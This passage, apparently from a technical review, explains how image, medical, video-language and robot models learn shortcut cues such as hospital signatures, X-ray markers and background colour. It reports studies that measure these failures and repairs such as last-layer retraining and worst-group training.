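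For photographs of people with fish, BiLRP highlighted the face in CLIP and the body in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The supervised network responded mainly to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' focus on the body to the cropping used in training. A person in the centre appears in both crops and is enough to match them, so representing the fish helps little. CLIP is trained to match pictures to captions, and text and faces often help with that.

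To measure the consequences, the researchers used an object detector to select photographs with people, then reweighted the species so that a person's presence no longer indicated the right answer. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. On these photographs, more than 70% of each network's errors were assignments to one of the six species that people most often hold or stand beside in ImageNet, compared with 55.4% of the supervised network's errors.

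All four networks did worse on both the photographs with people and those without than on the full test, which suggests that the two subsets weight the species differently. SimCLR was about as accurate with people as without them, so its 3.6-point drop is weak evidence that the people caused the errors, and the pattern of its errors is better evidence. Barlow Twins did 5.5 points worse with people in the picture, which supports this explanation more directly.

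### Removing CLIP's response to text

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP without retraining it. Its early layers produce feature maps, each of which records where in an image a particular pattern occurs. They found the maps in one early layer that responded most strongly to text and removed them:

| Maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
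| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logo without hurting performance on the original photographs, which supports the diagnosis that CLIP was responding to text. Removing twenty also removed something useful. Changing the representation can benefit every classifier built on it, but a classifier that needs to read road signs would lose useful information. Using the same method to stop a network relying on the people in the fish photographs would be riskier, because many tasks require a network to recognise people.

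The study's other example of unsupervised learning is a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compared each new image, pixel by pixel, with images of flawless products. It missed 4% of the defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images. The detector had been relying partly on fine pixel noise, which the new method smoothed away. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all images first raised it to 0.93. This detector compares raw pixels and learns no representation, so the example has little bearing on whether self-supervised and supervised networks learn the same features.

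### Different cues behind similar errors

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. The fish photographs support part of this, since SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network all learned from ImageNet with the same architecture but relied on different parts of the picture. CLIP is a less useful comparison because it learned from different images. The researchers also class it as unsupervised, although the captions it learned from often name what is in the picture. Without CLIP and PubMedCLIP, the evidence about label-free representations consists mainly of the results for SimCLR and Barlow Twins on the fish photographs.

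That still limits the claim that supervised and contrastive networks learn the same features. In the behavioural tests, the two made many of the same errors, but the tests used broad categories such as dog and chair. A network that represents people more strongly than fish could do as well as any other on these tests and still confuse a sturgeon with a coho salmon. The supervised network was generally less affected when the cue changed, losing 0.6 points with the logo and 2.0 with people in the picture.

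The supervised network's steadiness may not be a general benefit of labels, however. It was trained on ImageNet labels that distinguish exactly these fish and trucks, so training rewarded it for representing the differences between them. A fairer comparison would train it on labels for other classes and then fit a probe for the fish. Even with its advantage, it scored 4.3 points lower on the fish photographs without people than on the full test, a larger drop than the other three networks had. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that spurious correlations still undermine large foundation and self-supervised models.

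### Filling in hidden patches

Masked-image training has different shortcuts. Matching two crops by colour doesn't help a network fill in a hidden patch, but nearby patches do, since the pattern of grass around a gap is a good guide to what belongs in it. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that contrastive training favours shape and masked-image training favours texture. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding, that attention in the later layers of masked-image networks stays local, combining information from nearby patches.

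This preference for shape is relative, since contrastive ResNet-50s still followed texture more often than outline in the behavioural tests. Park and colleagues' result means that two networks trained without labels can favour different cues, not that contrastive networks use shape the way people do.

Lin and colleagues used images of white noise, in which every pixel is random, to study the effect of training networks to fill in patches. The features that a network computes for the patches of such an image should have no spatial pattern, but in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two successors of DINO, they formed smooth waves or grids across the image. These patterns came from the network and recurred across noise images. On a scale where 1 means that the features respond identically to every noise image, the average for the last layers was 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

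The patterns also affect ordinary photographs. In a mid-sized DINOv3, only 2% of directions carry them, but those directions hold 65% of the variation between patches. As a result, methods that find objects by grouping similar patches group them by pattern instead of by object. One such method, using this DINOv3, located an object correctly in 42.5% of the photographs in a standard collection. Lin and colleagues raised this to 68.1% by scaling down the affected directions, using measurements from a single noise image, so the information about objects was already present in the features.

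DINO's loss compares whole crops, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have a loss for predicting the features of hidden patches. To isolate the effect of that second loss, Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers that differed only in whether they used it. Only the one trained with the patch loss kept strong patterns in its last layer. Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches gives a network a strong prior about what a patch should contain, which then appears even when the image contains nothing.

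These patterns are not a shortcut in the strict sense, because they don't correspond to any cue in the training data. They also didn't make the features worse for classification. When Lin and colleagues continued training an existing network with and without the patch loss, the version that kept the loss was worse at finding objects but classified images at least as accurately.

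## Failures outside the training setting

Researchers rarely observe shortcuts causing harm. Most of the evidence about models built for practical use comes from tests in which researchers give a trained model data from a new hospital, rearrange a scene or remove one of the model's inputs, and then count the errors. The first year of the COVID-19 pandemic is a partial exception, since it provided evidence of models that weren't fit for use, though not of harm to patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review after that year found a lack of clinically viable models for medical images, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason.

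### What a drop in accuracy shows

Medical studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The classifier may have relied on a cue that became less useful, but the patients or the disease may also have changed, or the first score may have been high by chance. The researchers also divided the first set into training and test patients in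 200 ways, which shows how much the score depends on the division.

If a network relies on a shortcut, its errors should change with the cue, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy. To test this, researchers have to change only the cue, as in the experiments with planted cues.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on labeled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. They kept X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, for testing. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from them and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Its AUC was much lower on each training system separately than on the two together, at 0.805 for Mount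 Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 92% of all X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would correctly order about 73% of pairs in which one X-ray has pneumonia and the other doesn't. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same system, so the rule orders them at random. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

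A network could easily have learned this rule. When the researchers trained a separate network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, it was correct for over 99.9% of the X-rays from both systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not have hidden the source.

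This shows that the information was available, not that the pneumonia classifier used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Every set had pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, but they divided the cases between the systems differently. The last column gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from these shares:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana | AUC, hospital only |
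|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The score on the original systems rose with the imbalance between them, as you would expect if the networks used the hospital as a cue. This is strong evidence that those scores were inflated. The evidence that using this cue made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, and the one for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the highest (0.645 to 0.819).

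Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

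Some shortcuts would also work on X-rays from a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show a tube. A classifier that detects tubes could do well wherever doctors follow this practice, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers the same way to see what the networks learned. One dataset combined 408 positive images from a GitHub collection with 112,120 negative images from the NIH, much like the data that later misled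 the PubMedCLIP classifier. The other dataset also drew its positive and negative images from separate collections, but both were from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers tested each classifier on new images from its own dataset and on the other dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second. The drop still occurred when all the images came from one region.

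DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations. Simpler models generalised no better, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The labels also differed slightly in meaning, because the GitHub images came largely from scientific publications and probably showed clear signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

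Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the classifiers often highlighted the left and right markers, which are letters or tokens whose style differed between collections. The researchers therefore swapped the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the classifiers' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. In one positive image, substituting the marker from a negative image lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, which divides the odds by about 280. The odds were still about 79 to 1 in favour of COVID-19, so the classifier also relied on other evidence, which may or may not have been medical.

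Some of that other evidence could be shortcuts that work in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, and patients' shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease explain only a minority of the classifiers' performance. This inference assumes that the half lost at new hospitals came entirely from shortcuts, but their controls make it reasonable.

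Better collections can remove at least some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVID-19 collections using classifiers that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. Sharpness and contrast both helped to separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled. Neither helped in three collections that medical professionals had curated, including BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. The two findings are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues had combined those positives with negatives from elsewhere, and because sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible cues.

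### Hospital signatures in models trained without labels

Unlike those X-ray classifiers, many recent foundation models in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, learn without labels. Their inputs are scanned images of thin, stained slices of tissue. Dyes, laboratory procedures and scanners vary between hospitals, so each image carries traces of where it came from. Developers train small classifiers on the models' representations of these images, for example to identify a type of cancer.

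de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in a model's representation. Their robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, with both counts summed over all patches. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a linear classifier could identify the centre from its representation with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

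To test whether this affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues predicted each patch's cancer type from the most common type among its neighbours, then identified the neighbours that caused errors. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for all ten models, and it exceeded 95% for the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2. A linear probe might do better because it can ignore directions that mostly encode the centre, but only if centre and diagnosis aren't correlated in its labelled examples.

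Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models on 20,400 image tiles of tumours and normal tissue. For each tile, they measured the distance to the nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other centres, and to the nearest tiles with the other diagnosis from the same centre. The resulting margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the diagnosis matters more to the tile's position and negative if the centre does. These are some of the results:

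| Model | Accuracy for tumours | Accuracy for the centre | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

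CONCH and Hibou-L recognised tumours equally well but had very different margins, so testing their accuracy on familiar hospitals would not have distinguished them. Grisi and colleagues also report that linear probes fitted on models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy to shortcuts, which links the geometry to predictions.

The control in the last row, DINOv2-B, learned from ordinary photographs and had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models. Training on tissue images without labels therefore seems to have made the hospital more prominent in many models, although the models differ in other ways. Grisi and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for capturing any recurring structure in the images. This fits the experiments with competing features, in which contrastive networks learned whatever distinguished the images and survived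 the augmentations.

Changing the scanner alone may have little effect. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the cancer grades that models assigned to the same prostate slides when scanned on three devices. Most slides received the same grade each time, and most of the other grades differed by a single step. Average agreement between scanners was 0.905 for classifiers built on UNI and 0.929 for those built on Virchow2, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the tissue and stain were the same in every scan, so the comparison tested only one of the ways hospitals differ.

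*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that these models still suffer from scanner bias. The study's tasks included predicting a gene mutation from images of lung cancer. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by patterns they can see, while the visible signs of a mutation may be so faint that small differences between scanners matter.

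Correcting the images doesn't fully solve the problem either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues still found a drop in accuracy across centres after they standardised the slides' colours and adjusted the representations. Further training appears more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). The fine-tuning raised a later version of the robustness index towards 0.9 for every model tested, with little change in how often neighbouring images shared a class. Pathology models can apparently represent the biology without such a strong hospital signature.

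### Answering questions about a video from the text

A model that receives both text and images can answer a question about an image from the text alone. For example, it can answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is, without using the picture. Research from 2017 onwards has shown that models often do this. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, studied the same problem in language models that accept video.

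They fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions about short clips, with options such as moving an object to the left or to the right. First they removed every question that the original model answered correctly three times in a row without the video. They then compared accuracy with and without the video, both on similar questions and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and more varied wording. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters:

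| Questions | Model | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | original | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Like the training data | fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | original | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% |

After fine-tuning, the model could answer half of the questions like those in its training data without any visual input. Shin and colleagues found the same effect in all seven models they tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning let each model answer at least another fifth of the questions from the text alone. The effect was already substantial with 1,000 training questions and after one pass through the data, so neither a small dataset nor excessive training explains it.

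The cue seems to lie in the wording of the answers. Text-only accuracy rose by 30.2 points when the researchers reordered the options on every pass, compared with 30.5 points without reordering. They could not identify the exact pattern, but the incorrect options came from other descriptions of actions, and something in the wording may have indicated which option was correct.

Knowing which answers are likely isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who can't see a clip clearly would also favour the more common action. On questions like those in the training data, the video added 39.8 points after fine-tuning, up from 29.8 before. On Perception Test, however, it added 22.8 points instead of 39.8. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had displaced some of what the model previously took from the video.

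Part of that change may come from how they selected the questions. They removed the questions that the original model answered correctly, which left many that it consistently gets wrong and put its text-only accuracy below chance. A model that merely guessed differently would score higher. Random guessing would raise text-only accuracy on Perception Test from 21.3% to 33% if each question has three options, or to 25% if each has four. The selection can't account for the 49.8% on questions like those in the training data, because that is far above chance.

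More worryingly, the fine-tuned model was fairly confident on Perception Test without the video, even though most of its answers were wrong. Shin and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread probability over the options, from 0% when it put everything on one option to 100% when it gave them all equal probability. Without the video, its uncertainty was only 33%, but it answered just 38.3% of the questions correctly.

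Results were more favourable on five other sets of benchmark questions. Text-only accuracy rose by 4.0 to 13.5 points, but accuracy with the video also improved on four of the sets, by as much as 11.8 points. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model both a shortcut and something useful about videos.

### Robots that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. If every demonstration of one task has a brown background and every demonstration of another has a white one, the model can choose the task by the background and ignore the instruction. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested for this by training on two tasks, each paired with its own cue, and swapping the cues at test time.

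Their shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue instead of the one in the instruction. They ran the test in two simulators. In one, the cue was a large difference in camera angle, and in the other the colour of the background. "Usual" is the success rate with the pairs from training, and "crossed" is the success rate after the swap:

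| Model | Angle: usual | Angle: crossed | Angle: shortcut rate | Background: usual | Background: crossed | Background: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 100% |

π0 and π0.5 followed the cue in nearly every crossed trial. SmolVLA also failed almost every time, but never by attempting the wrong task. Its success rate in the second simulator fell from 98% to 5%, and anyone who saw only these two numbers would probably have blamed a shortcut. The shortcut rate shows that it failed in some other way when the combination was unfamiliar.

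All the models in each simulator learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain the differences between them. Size doesn't explain them either, because SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-language model, and SmolVLA-VLM is SmolVLA without pretraining on robot actions. Both changes increased the shortcut rate.

Gerigk and colleagues could also predict the shortcut rate without running the robot. They computed the average representation for each of the two training pairs, then checked which average a crossed example was closer to:

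margin = (distance to the pair with the same task − distance to the pair with the same cue) / distance between the two pairs

A positive margin means that the cue influences the representation more than the instruction does. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the rankings by margin and by shortcut rate agreed closely (rank correlation 0.83). This margin is the same idea as the one for pathology images, with the sign reversed.

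The effect also appeared on a physical robot, which had to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the colour of the cup matched the side in training, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background also matched the side, it followed these cues in every crossed trial, although it succeeded in every trial with the usual pairs. The researchers trained only one copy of each model for these physical tests. The setup also had just two tasks and a perfect correlation, so the rates are weak evidence of how often robots with more varied training would make such mistakes.

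### A second model as a backup

One common safeguard is to run a second model on the same input and compare the answers. This works well if the two models fail on different inputs. If supervised and self-supervised networks learn the same shortcuts, pairing one with the other adds little protection.

Error consistency (κ) makes it possible to estimate how much. If two models both have an error rate e, they fail together on a share of inputs equal to

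e² + κ × e × (1 − e)

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of inputs. If their κ is 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. An alarm that goes off whenever the models disagree would then miss 55% of the first model's errors, instead of 10%. The relative difference is larger for more accurate models. With error rates of 1%, independent models fail together on one input in 10,000, and models with a κ of 0.5 on about one in 200.

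A κ of 0.5 is plausible for image networks. In the behavioural tests, a ResNet-50 and a VGG network trained on the same photographs had values between 0.56 and 0.74 on sketches, silhouettes and similar images. Errors can also be correlated between self-supervised networks trained by different methods. The six that Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared were all correct on 58% of ImageNet's validation images and all wrong on 16%. None can therefore have been wrong on more than 42%, and six networks with that error rate and independent errors would all be wrong on only about 0.5%. Some of the shared errors presumably come from ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, and choosing a different backup network wouldn't prevent those.

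These values come from ordinary object recognition, and a test on familiar data can miss errors that shortcuts cause two models to share. Suppose two robots each fail independently on 10% of ordinary tasks, but both fail whenever the background doesn't match the instruction. On a test without mismatches, κ is 0 and both fail on 1% of tasks. If 5% of the tasks in use have a mismatch, both fail on 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Developers therefore need to measure shared errors on data in which the likely shortcut cues have changed.

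The pathology results suggest that the choice of models matters. With Virchow2, 12.9% of tiles lacked a positive margin, and with Hibou-L, 99.3% did. At least 12.2% of tiles therefore lacked one with both models, which is nearly all of the tiles that lacked one with Virchow2. For Virchow2 and CONCH, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 12.9%, and would be about 2.9% if the two were independent. A tile without a positive margin won't always lead to an error, but comparing the models tile by tile would show which pairs share the fewest weaknesses.

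Judging by the behavioural tests, using different training data is more promising than using a different loss or architecture. But developers often use the same public collections. Several of the early COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues examined were trained on positives and negatives from separate sources, combined in much the same way, so a second opinion from another of them could have depended on the same markers.

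A person may be a better backup than a second network. Ordinary ImageNet networks had a κ with people of about 0.2 or less on altered images. If a network and a person were each wrong on 10% of inputs, a κ of 0.2 would mean that both were wrong on 2.8%. But a person only helps when they can judge the answer. *HERO* (2026) argues that pathology models are most useful where they detect what a pathologist cannot see, such as mutations. A pathologist can't check those predictions just by looking at the slide.

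## Repairs, and where they locate the shortcut

Repairing only one part of a classifier also tests where the shortcut lies. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, almost eliminated CLIP's response to logos by removing a few feature maps from one early layer. If a new final layer is enough to make a network classify by the bird instead of the background, the network's representation must already have contained information about the bird. If a new layer isn't enough, the representation may have lost that information, in which case only different training or different images could bring it back. The repaired part need not be the original cause, though. Retraining a final layer can correct a reliance on the background that the layer learned from unbalanced images.

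### An average that hides a failing group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that many of these experiments use, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of a lake or an ocean, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water, and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

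Each combination of bird and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. An invented example shows why researchers report it:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
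| All | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The average is excellent, but the worst-group accuracy is 40%. Classifying the other 12 waterbirds on land correctly would raise the average by only 1.2 points. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in a ResNet-50 they trained in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy, weighted by the size of the groups in training, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

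### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the fault lies in the last layer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of other examples in which all groups are equally large.

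They repeated the third step ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image tasks and two text tasks. The last column is for a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group.

| Task | Spurious cue | Ordinary training | New last layer | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
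| CelebA (is the hair blond?) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (do two sentences conflict?) | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Like any linear probe, a new last layer can only use what the representation contains. Suppose the representation contains a number b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a number g, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the old layer computes b + 2g, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data, g does not predict the type of bird, so a new layer learns to use b alone and classifies the bird correctly. If the representation did not contain b, no choice of weights could do better than chance on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that real networks behave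 similarly, with the scores for a Waterbirds image close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but about 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds even though it could have classified every training image from the background alone.

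These networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird, so the bird features may have come from there. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on stacked pairs of images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always agreed, a new last layer still worked if the lower image showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that a supervised network retained little information about the photographs in their paired images. When the cue is perfect and the intended feature is much harder, the representation can be at fault as well as the classifier.

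The last layer also accounts for only part of texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on photographs with the textures of paintings, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same photographs raised it to 81.4%, so retraining the last layer achieved about a fifth of that increase.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought large improvements when the new data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation. They had suspected that the original training squeezes each class into a tight cluster dominated by its largest group, and that fresh data lets the new layer avoid this distortion. The original cause of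 the shortcut therefore seems to be the unbalanced data, even though the repair changes only the last layer.

Some versions of the method appear to work without group labels. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the right answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues found that this works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly, since the original network tends to fail on the small groups.

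The repair has been less convincing outside the standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### The same repair on self-supervised representations

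*A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) compares ordinary and group-balanced last layers on self-supervised DINOv2 networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the smallest and largest networks tested (21 million and 1.1 billion parameters). For Animals, it gives worst-class accuracy.

| Test | Small, ordinary | Small, balanced | Large, ordinary | Large, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
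| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 74.9% | 77.7% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| Cat vs. Dog | 56.0% | 54.5% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Animals | 63.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 76.6% |

On Waterbirds, the small network improved from 72.7% to 90.4%, about as much as the supervised ResNet-50, which improved from 74.9% to 92.9%. The ordinary probe on DINOv2 was the only part that had learned from Waterbirds, so the dataset's labelled images must have taught it to favour the background. This is good evidence that a last layer trained with labels can give supervised and self-supervised networks the same shortcut. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining images.

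The representation matters too. The large network's ordinary probe reached 92.8% without balancing, probably because the larger network made the birds easier to separate.

Balancing didn't help on Cat vs. Dog, where the contexts in the test photographs do not occur in the training photographs. Animals also has new contexts, but there balancing helped the small network considerably. A probe may learn to ignore the contexts in its balanced data and still be misled by new ones, but that alone would not explain why the results differ.

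Other self-supervised networks have had far lower worst-group accuracy. On one benchmark in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), SimCLR averaged 76.2% accuracy but reached 19.2% on its worst group, and a masked autoencoder averaged 74.9% but reached 17.6%. The paper's remedy raised the worst-group figures only to 24.9% and 22.1%.

### Training on the worst group

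Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over networks: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

In practice, training keeps a weight q_g for each group. At every step it multiplies q_g by e^(η × loss in g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 1.2. With η = 1, the fourth group's weight rises to 0.50 after one step, so its images have more influence on the network.

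At first this hardly worked, because large networks can memorise every training image, including the rare ones. All the groups soon have a loss near zero, and reweighting them has no effect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with worst-group training, so neither the penalty nor the new objective was enough alone. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty.

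This repair worked, so the unbalanced images contained enough information to learn the intended feature. Ordinary training may also have represented that feature, since a new last layer on an ordinary representation did about as well. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which ordinary representations were highly competitive with those from worst-group training.

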